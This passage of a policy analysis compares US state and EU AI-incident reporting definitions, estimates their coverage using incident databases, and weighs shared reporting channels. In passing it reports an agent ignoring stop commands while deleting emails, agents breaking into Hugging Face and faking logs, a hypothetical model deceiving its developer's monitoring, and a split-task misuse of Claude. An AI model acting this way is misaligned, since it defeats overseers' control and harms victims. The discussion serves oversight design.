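Most recorded incidents receive low severity ratings. The tracker rates each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), though the data also contain 0s. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents received a 1 for direct financial harm, and only 10 received a 5. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident has scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

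Giudici and colleagues' main finding is that ratings for environmental and infrastructure harms are the most strongly concentrated at particular levels. They suggest that these harms may deserve closer examination, but warn that high concentration does not mean greater severity. In their data, it mostly means lower severity. Their main index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and environmental harm scores 0.461 because almost every incident has the lowest rating.

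The ratings are not very reliable. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Their agreement on which EU AI Act risk level applied was 0.56. Several language models matched the experts' final severity ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, though that is a low standard. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level until the researchers rewrote the instructions.

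Coders can agree on whether an event was fraud or discrimination, but they agree much less on how severe it was. This matters for comparing the laws because the state definition depends heavily on severity, and the European one depends on both severity and the Act's risk levels.

### How many incidents each trigger would catch

Atherton's ten groups allow a rough estimate. The last two columns apply the legal definitions to the typical case in each group, so individual incidents may differ.

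| Group | Incidents | State definition | EU definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | No | Unlikely |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | No | Unlikely |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 19 | No | Unlikely |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | No | Unlikely |
| Sexual images | 12 | No | Possible |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | No | Unlikely |
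| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | Only on a broad reading | Strong candidates |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Possible | Possible |
| Policing, benefits and other institutional decisions | 8 | No | Strong candidates |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | No | Strong candidates |

Applying the state laws starts with removing the eight groups marked "No", which contain 126 of the 148 incidents. Some robotaxis injured people, but nobody has shown that they run on models above the computing threshold. The hardest of the 126 to rule out is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved. The state definition excludes lawful federal activity, and it covers an attack of this kind only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

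That leaves at most 22 incidents, or 15%, that could count. The 11 chatbot cases count only if a model that responds badly to a suicidal or violent user is "out of control", which is the less convincing reading. The agent cases mostly concern accounts, money and data, so without an injury they count only if a model deceived its developer. In one, an agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. In another, an agent inside Meta gave advice that allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees. Neither description suggests that the agent deceived its developer. A reasonable estimate is therefore that zero or one of the 148 incidents counts, which is less than 1%.

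The severity ratings support the same conclusion. Even if all 10 incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm had caused more than $1 billion in property damage, which is unlikely, they would make up 0.7% of the tracker's total. The share for the whole database is probably lower than for the recent batch, because few if any models passed the computing threshold before 2025.

The European estimate requires assuming that each event happened in the EU after the postponed high-risk rules take effect. The strong candidates total 24 incidents, or 16%. The chatbot group includes deaths and injuries linked to large general-purpose models, while the other two groups include uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing. Adding the sexual images and the agent cases brings the total to 47, or 32%. These added cases would count only if, for example, a sufficiently large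 model made the images or an agent seriously damaged property. The estimate excludes robotaxi incidents because Article 73 does not apply to road vehicles.

The estimate would be lower under the Commission's draft reading, which covers rights violations only on a large scale. In two of the eight institutional cases, one person was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error, and many of the sexual-image cases have a single victim. The share would then probably be about a tenth, made up mostly of the chatbot cases and a few that affected large numbers of applicants, employees or students.

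The tracker provides a cross-check. It classifies 35% of incidents as high-risk under the AI Act and another 3% as prohibited. The similarity to the 32% above is partly a coincidence, because the tracker's figure ignores whether the outcome was serious enough to report and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models. The figure also comes from the classification that language models found hardest.

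So the European definition could cover between a tenth and a third of recorded incidents, and the state definition less than a hundredth. These are the shares of incidents that could fit each definition, not the shares that companies must report while the EU's high-risk rules are postponed.

### Harms that neither definition catches

Scams, political fakes and errors in formal documents make up 71 of the 148 incidents (48%), and few of them would meet either definition. When a criminal clones a daughter's voice to persuade her mother to send $13,000, nobody suffers a bodily injury and no model deceives its developer. In Europe the loss might count as harm to property, but the Commission's draft describes property that somebody can no longer use, which does not fit stolen savings well. A general voice generator is also not a listed high-risk system.

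Often there is also nobody who could file a report. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use that Allmendinger and colleagues found, 1,706 have no named organisation that supplied or used the AI system. If the police cannot tell which program produced a cloned voice, the program's maker cannot be expected to know that it was used. The police and the banks may still record the crime.

Some larger attacks may also fall outside both definitions. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a state-linked attacker who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and had Anthropic's model Claude carry them out. They argue that the European draft would not clearly cover this attack, because the harm came from many small steps. The attack would not obviously fit any of the four state categories either. The same article describes a Russian network, Pravda, that planted propaganda which several AI models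 then repeated. This may damage public debate, but it would be hard to identify an incident, a victim or a breach of rights law.

### What the databases miss

Most entries in incident databases depend on press coverage. If journalists ignore an event and nobody sues, it will probably never be recorded. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and stories in English.

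An editor can change the totals by searching harder in one place. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents in the May-to-July batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The cases are real, but their number reflects one editor's research more than where political deepfakes are common. For the same reason, the number of new entries is a poor guide to trends. The database added 148 incidents in these three months, compared with 108 from November 2025 to January 2026 in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), but some of the 148 happened years ago. In the OECD's data, the number of incidents has risen, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

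Discrimination is especially likely to be missing, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have nothing to tell a journalist. The AI Incident Database's rules add to the problem by requiring a specific event. Atherton and McGregor classify a study that finds a harmful pattern without identifying particular cases as an "issue", not an incident. Proof that a hiring tool passes far fewer women than men might therefore not enter the incident count until somebody sued. The tracker assigns 16% of incidents to discrimination and toxicity, but this is not an estimate of how much discrimination AI causes, because cases are likely to be missing and one entry may cover thousands of people.

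Events inside laboratories are missing because the database normally excludes errors that stay within testing and because developers rarely publish them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the documentation and system access needed to diagnose a failure, while outsiders cannot analyse internal records. Wei and Heim add that the public databases lack industry support and often omit details engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Company filings do not fill the gap. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to SEC filings, companies themselves reported only 33, or 1.7%.

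The hypothetical case of the model that faked its own logs would therefore probably never appear in any of the four databases. The state estimates that less than 1% of publicly known incidents would meet the definition, but this estimate leaves out the events the deception category is aimed at, which the public does not know about. California could receive several reports a year that match nothing in the databases.

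Incident databases count some incidents more than once and miss others that nobody reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says their totals are probably still lower bounds on the true numbers for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for fraud, since many victims are too embarrassed to tell anyone, but less certain for fatal robotaxi crashes, which journalists rarely miss.

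### What the record can settle

Critics of the state laws can use these data to argue that legislators focused on the wrong harms. Most incidents in the public record involve fraud, fake images, faulty products, discrimination or misinformation, and the laws require reports of almost none of them. On this view, a government that wants to know how AI harms people should start with the harms already happening.

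Defenders of a narrow trigger can correctly reply that a record of past events is weak evidence about rare disasters. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a ten-year record would contain no catastrophe about 90% of the time. Ten years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%. These figures also assume a constant risk, but frontier models have existed for much less than ten years and keep becoming more capable.

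The data support the critics on coverage, because the state definition leaves out nearly all publicly known harm. This would be true even if the estimate that it covers less than 1% of incidents were several times too low. The data do not show that frontier laws must cover that harm, because other laws may deal with it better. The European definition probably leaves out at least two-thirds of the same incidents, so the data also count against presenting it as complete.

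The databases cannot be used to settle the two sides' disagreement about the size of catastrophic risk. But if catastrophes are too rare to count, officials have to learn from warning signs such as stolen model weights, model escapes and deception, which newspapers are least likely to discover. The defenders' argument is therefore a reason to collect reports of those signs, but the state reporting triggers mostly do not cover them.

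## Whether one reporting channel could take both kinds of harm

A government that wants reports of both stolen model weights and biased hiring tools can collect them together or separately. Collecting them together could mean that both kinds of harm share a legal definition, that companies report both on the same form or website, or that the same authority investigates both. A country can adopt any of these without the others. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, is a single point of contact for reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. It passes each report to the agency responsible, so the same contact point serves many definitions and investigators.

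### One definition

The EU already uses one definition of "serious incident", Article 3(49) of the AI Act, for both hiring tools and frontier models. The definition has barely been tested on hiring tools, because the rules that make them high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Companies that sell these tools have had little practical need to decide whether a gap between men's and women's results is a serious incident.

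The definition has been a poor guide for providers of the most capable models, who have had to use it since August 2025. The Commission had to add stolen model weights through a reporting template. OpenAI apparently reported the German wiki case, which fits none of the four outcomes, but had not reported RubyGems by mid-September. On the rights side, the Commission's draft guidance adds a "large scale" test that the Act does not contain. The two kinds of product therefore formally share a definition, but their makers rely on separate guidance with different deadlines.

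One clear benefit of a shared reporting channel is that a frontier developer in the EU cannot leave rights for others to deal with, as it can under the American state laws.

A list of harms helps an office sort the reports it has received, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to send one. A single definition would have to cover both the theft of model weights, which may not have harmed anyone yet, and a biased tool, which harms people without any event an engineer would notice. That definition would include almost anything that has caused harm or might cause it, which is roughly what the OECD means by incidents and hazards together. The OECD's monitor has found about 19,000 of those in the news alone.

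Vague definitions also help companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry, where the American safety regulator had not made clear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over. Some manufacturers denied that any defect existed, or that the problem concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

### One form

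A shared form is easier, and the OECD has already written one. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain how they built it. They gathered 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international register of product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps. Only seven are mandatory:

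- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale that runs from "hazard" to "disaster";
- the type of harm.

The form's types of harm include physical, psychological, economic and environmental harm, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to human or fundamental rights. The form can therefore take both of the invented cases. The maker of the hiring tool would tick the box for rights and probably the one for economic harm. The developer whose model faked its logs would choose "hazard". It would have trouble choosing a type of harm because there was none, but it could choose "other" and explain.

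The form has no question about whether a model deceived its developer, a frontier-risk concern, or about how different groups of people fared, a rights concern. It has a question about when the incident first occurred but none about when the company learned of it, although most of the legal deadlines are counted from that day. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are all optional. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more questions mandatory, so an authority could also fill these gaps, for example by adding the state laws' question about internal use.

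The OECD form standardises the information in reports but leaves each country to decide who must report, when, and what happens next. The European Commission says it is trying to align its approach to reports on high-risk systems with the OECD framework. Alignment would make European reports easier to compare with others, even if the reports went to different offices.

### One point of entry

The EU has also been considering a single website for reporting digital incidents. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 in a separate bill from the one that postponed the high-risk rules, although both carry the name Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, lists five sets of rules that the website would serve:

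- cybersecurity in essential services (NIS2);
- data protection (GDPR);
- digital resilience in finance (DORA);
- the resilience of critical services (CER);
- electronic identity (eIDAS).

The AI Act is not on the list. The telecoms company Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* likewise describes AI incident reporting as "not yet included".

Under the proposal, a company could submit information once and have it count under several laws. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) quotes the proposal's reasoning that these laws often require overlapping facts. According to a survey in the Commission's presentation, 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would have run the website, but the same national authorities would have received the reports and kept their existing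 powers.

The Commission estimated savings of at least €41.5 million a year for 160,000 organisations, or about €260 each. That is too little to justify much upheaval. The better argument for a single channel is that companies would send more reports and authorities could compare them.

Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states objected to the central website's complexity and to the risk of collecting so much sensitive information in one place. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Council's version would replace the website with one entry point in each member state and an information point for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A Council working paper describes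 the information point as a public website that tells companies when, where and how to report, and may redirect them to national forms. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that talks on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

Some companies want AI reports included. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks for a single entry point that also covers the AI Act, with one template. It suggests deadlines of around 72 hours, counted from when a company confirms an incident. This timing could work for a break-in, but it suits discrimination badly because 72 hours is too short to analyse hiring results and a company might never "confirm" that it had discriminated. The Workday case, over whether discrimination occurred, has been in court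 since 2023.

The proposal shows that one entry point can take reports about both rights and security. GDPR breach notices depend on the risk to people's rights, while the cybersecurity laws on the list protect services and networks. But both kinds of report often start from the same event, such as a hacker copying a customer database, whereas a biased hiring tool usually involves no such event.

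### One investigating authority

The case for a single investigator is weaker, because the two kinds of harm require different skills and few people have both. An authority investigating a break-in by an AI agent needs engineers who can read system logs, reconstruct what the agent did and test whether the model could do it again. For a biased hiring tool, it needs statisticians to compare how groups of applicants fared and lawyers to judge whether the employer had a good reason for the difference.

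The two investigations also need different levels of secrecy. Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of a security weakness can help attackers, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning from them. In a discrimination case, secrecy can harm rejected applicants, who cannot claim compensation if nobody tells them that a tool treated them unfairly. The investigator still has to protect their personal data.

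A break-in may need a response within hours, since the agent could still be inside somebody's systems. Proof of discrimination takes longer to collect, but the harm continues in the meantime. In the invented example, the hiring tool passed 20% of women and 30% of men, and 50 women applied each day, so about five women lost a chance at a job with every day of delay.

One agency could employ both kinds of specialist. The US National Transportation Safety Board has specialist staff who investigate accidents in aviation, rail, shipping and other kinds of transport. Wei and Heim credit much of its success to its having no power to regulate, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. But the board looks for causes and leaves enforcement to others, and a woman who lost a job because of a biased tool needs someone who can order a remedy.

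The EU is about to try partly merging the two channels, since the AI Office will receive both kinds of report when a company builds a hiring tool on its own model. This could help if a tool's bias came from the model, because the Office could ask what other products use that model. But a handful of dramatic break-ins could also take up the time of the staff who should be reading the hiring reports.

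### What other fields have learned

Data protection shows that a duty based on people's rights can produce many reports. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 130,000 in total. The duty is workable partly because a company only has to judge whether a breach puts people at risk, not whether anyone broke the law. Judging that risk is easier than judging whether a hiring tool has infringed equality law.

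Many of these notices are probably unnecessary. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the British regulator said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. The Commission now proposes to require notices only when the risk is high, to publish a common list of high-risk breaches, and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Smaller organisations asked for the extra day, partly because of weekends.

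Other breaches go unreported. In DLA Piper's figures, Dutch organisations filed more notices than German ones, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Breaches are probably not that much more common in the Netherlands, so either the Dutch report too much or the Germans too little. American evidence suggests that companies use the exceptions they are given. Wei and Heim cite research which found that, where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

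The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million medical device reports a year. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. An analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that manufacturers supply 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

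Researchers, not accident reports, showed how badly pulse oximeters can perform on darker skin. These devices clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen levels. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared the readings with blood tests from the same patients and found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A nurse who saw a single normal reading had no reason to report anything, and the pattern appeared only when somebody compared groups.

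American aviation separates serious accidents from everything else. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, which number roughly 1,200 a year in civil aviation. Lesser problems go to NASA's confidential system, which, according to Wei and Heim, has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year. If someone uses it to report an accident or a crime, NASA passes the report on without the usual confidentiality.

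American railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI may be more like the railways than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and share little technical information, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

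Wei and Heim turn their nine case studies into seven choices that any AI reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | What other industries suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Each group knows different things, and people trust a body that cannot punish them |
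| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not take both safety and rights reports |
| Stage of the danger | Anything from a flaw to actual harm | Near misses and harm often go through the same system |
| Obligation | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory duties mostly cover severe harm |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear reprisals; companies rarely report anonymously |
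| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or enforcement | Fear of legal liability discourages reports |

The paper considers both separate systems for rights and safety reports and a single system that sends each report to the right place. It recommends neither and concludes that the question needs more research. It suggests that reporting systems have usually kept the two apart partly because people used to commit most rights violations. That reason is weaker now that software makes decisions such as rejecting job applicants.

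### Arguments for joining the channels

The same mistake can cause both kinds of harm. If a company stops testing its updates properly, one update might make a hiring tool biased and another might make a coding agent mishandle passwords. Two offices that didn't share their reports would each see an isolated fault. But nobody knows how common such shared causes are, and many biased tools come from companies that have never trained a frontier model.

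A stronger argument for a single channel is that one event can cause both kinds of harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected passwords, and some of these may have been personal data. Similarly, if an AI medical device underestimated how ill Black patients were, its European maker might have to report the injuries to the medical-device regulator and the discrimination under the AI Act. Splitting an event between two reports makes it harder for either authority to understand. A duty to forward reports would solve much of this problem without a merger, and Article 73 already contains such a duty for rights.

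Separate channels also leave gaps and create duplication. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements in the United States, run by 22 agencies. A company subject to many such rules may report the same event several times, while a company whose product none of them covers reports nothing.

In an October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argue that the people who know about an incident may not know which law it breaks, or even who made the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot see what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves from one device to the next. If criminals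 used such a worm, its victims would be the first to notice.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run AI agents. They would judge a system's risk by its autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in, rather than by the computing power used to train it. The setting matters most for rights. A hiring system may have no autonomy and use no tools, but it is used in decisions about people's livelihoods. The EU uses much the same reasoning when it lists high-risk uses.

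Matias and Zhang also argue that investigators should be independent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, gives the model an incentive to mislead the people who test it or investigate an incident, and scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Companies also have reasons to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strict rules on investigators' conflicts of interest. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why such rules matter, because OpenAI decided which 18 days the investigators could examine.

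They also warn anyone designing a shared form that no accepted standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, so different companies might describe the same event in incompatible ways. The OECD form helps with reporting but does not give investigators a method for establishing a cause.

### Arguments for keeping them apart

An urgent report could get lost in a busy shared system. Suppose a combined office received 130,000 reports a year, about as many as Europe's data protection authorities do, and 20 of them concerned stolen model weights or escaped agents. If its sorting software wrongly marked 1% of the others as urgent, staff would have to find the 20 real emergencies among about 1,300 false alarms.

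The office could avoid most of this by giving frontier developers their own login. There are few of them, so the office could read each of their reports on the day it arrived. The login would not help with reports from victims, who would use the same public form as everyone else. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by agents it did not develop.

A single channel might also extend the secrecy of one kind of report to the other. If a legislature added discrimination to one of the American state systems and kept its exemption from public-records requests, a company could report a biased tool and the public might never learn the tool's name. The FDA avoids this within a single system by publishing device reports in a searchable database after removing trade secrets and details that would identify patients. AI laws could likewise set a different level of secrecy for each kind of report, though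 officials would still be tempted to label anything embarrassing a security matter.

The two kinds of report come from different people, too. A few large companies know most about frontier models, while information about a hiring tool is spread among its maker, hundreds of employers and thousands of applicants. A form that suits a security engineer would confuse a rejected job applicant. The FDA handles this with separate forms for manufacturers, health professionals and patients within one system.

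Even a simple public form might attract few reports. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. A shared channel would therefore need a rule requiring companies to pass on serious complaints.

### A design that shares the form but not the trigger

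One way to test these arguments is to imagine a system with one intake office and one basic form, but separate triggers, deadlines and investigators. The form contains the OECD's seven mandatory questions and adds the date, the country, the AI system's name, the day the reporter learned of the problem, and whether the danger is continuing. Reporters may answer "unknown" to any question.

| Kind of report | Trigger | First report due | Investigator | What the public learns |
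| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control and security | Stolen frontier model weights, an agent break-in, or a model that deceives its developer's monitoring, even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours | A technical AI safety office | A summary once the developer has fixed the flaw |
| Death or serious injury | A probable link to an AI system | 72 hours | The regulator for that product or sector | The product and the type of injury |
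| Rights | A gap between groups that luck is unlikely to explain, or another sign that a system puts many people's rights at risk | 30 days | An equality or data protection authority | The product, the group affected and how to complain |

The trigger for reporting harm to rights would be based on risk, as in data protection, so a company would not have to decide whether it had broken the law. Companies that sell hiring tools would have to compare results between groups every month, because otherwise a company could keep the 30-day reporting period from starting by not checking. That deadline is twice as long as the AI Act's 15 days but much shorter than the 90 days in the Colorado law that never took effect.

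The intake office would send a copy of each report to every authority whose type of harm the reporter had ticked, and name one of them to lead. It would not investigate anything itself. Technical details of a security flaw would go in a sealed annex that only the safety office could open.

A shorter form for affected people would ask only for what they were likely to know, such as the employer's name and the date of the rejection. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) also favour a mixed system of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports that follow common standards.

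### Where a break-in gets stuck

In the Hugging Face case, the design would have helped in some ways. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on 16 July, when it announced the breach, and written "unknown" in the field for the agents' developer. It would have ticked the boxes for property and, if the agents had reached personal data, for rights. The data protection authority and the safety office would then have received the same report on the same day.

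The safety office could next have asked every frontier developer to check whether the agents were its own. If developers had 72 hours to answer, OpenAI would have had to reply by 19 July, only two days before it made its role public. The gain could have been much larger in the RubyGems case, where four months passed before outside researchers disclosed the activity.

The sealed annex would have hindered the data protection authority. To decide whether Hugging Face had protected its staff's passwords properly, the authority would have needed to know how the agents got in, which the annex is meant to keep secret. Some of the authority's inspectors could obtain permission to read the annex, but a small authority may have nobody with the right training.

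The first report would also have been incomplete. Until the evidence of faked logs came out in late August, the intake office would probably have treated the event as an ordinary break-in rather than a case of a model deceiving its developer. The design therefore has to require the developer to supply new facts as they appear and let an authority reclassify the report. Even so, it could not have produced a report in May, when OpenAI noticed irregular activity but did not recognise it as worth reporting.

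### Where a discrimination pattern gets stuck

The hypothetical hiring tool is a harder case. Suppose it starts marking women down on the first day of a month, and 50 men and 50 women apply each day. By day 10, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The provider runs its monthly comparison on day 30, sees that women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, and takes the full 30 days it is allowed to report. By day 60, the tool has wrongly screened out about 300 women. Reporting by then is much better than six months of silence but still slow, so a provider that finds a gap this large should have to tell employers at once.

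This timetable also assumes that the provider can see the results. If the employers own the applicants' data, as Workday says its customers do, the law would have to make them send totals for each group to the provider. Even then, the totals would often leave out ethnicity and disability.

Complaints from applicants would be unlikely to reveal the pattern either. Over 100 days, the tool would reject 4,000 women and 3,500 men. If one in 500 of them complained, the authority would receive eight complaints from women and seven from men, which would look normal. Even if every rejected applicant complained, only 53% of the complaints would come from women. The authority would need roughly 1,800 complaints, from nearly a quarter of everyone rejected, to be reasonably sure that the difference from 50% was not due to chance.

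Complaints could still give the authority a reason to ask questions. If 15 people complained about the same tool, the authority could require its maker to hand over the pass rates, which would settle the matter much faster than waiting for more complaints. But the applicants would first need to know that software had assessed them, and which product. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but that duty has been postponed. Until it applies, the 15 complaints would probably name 15 different employers, and the intake office would have no way to connect them.
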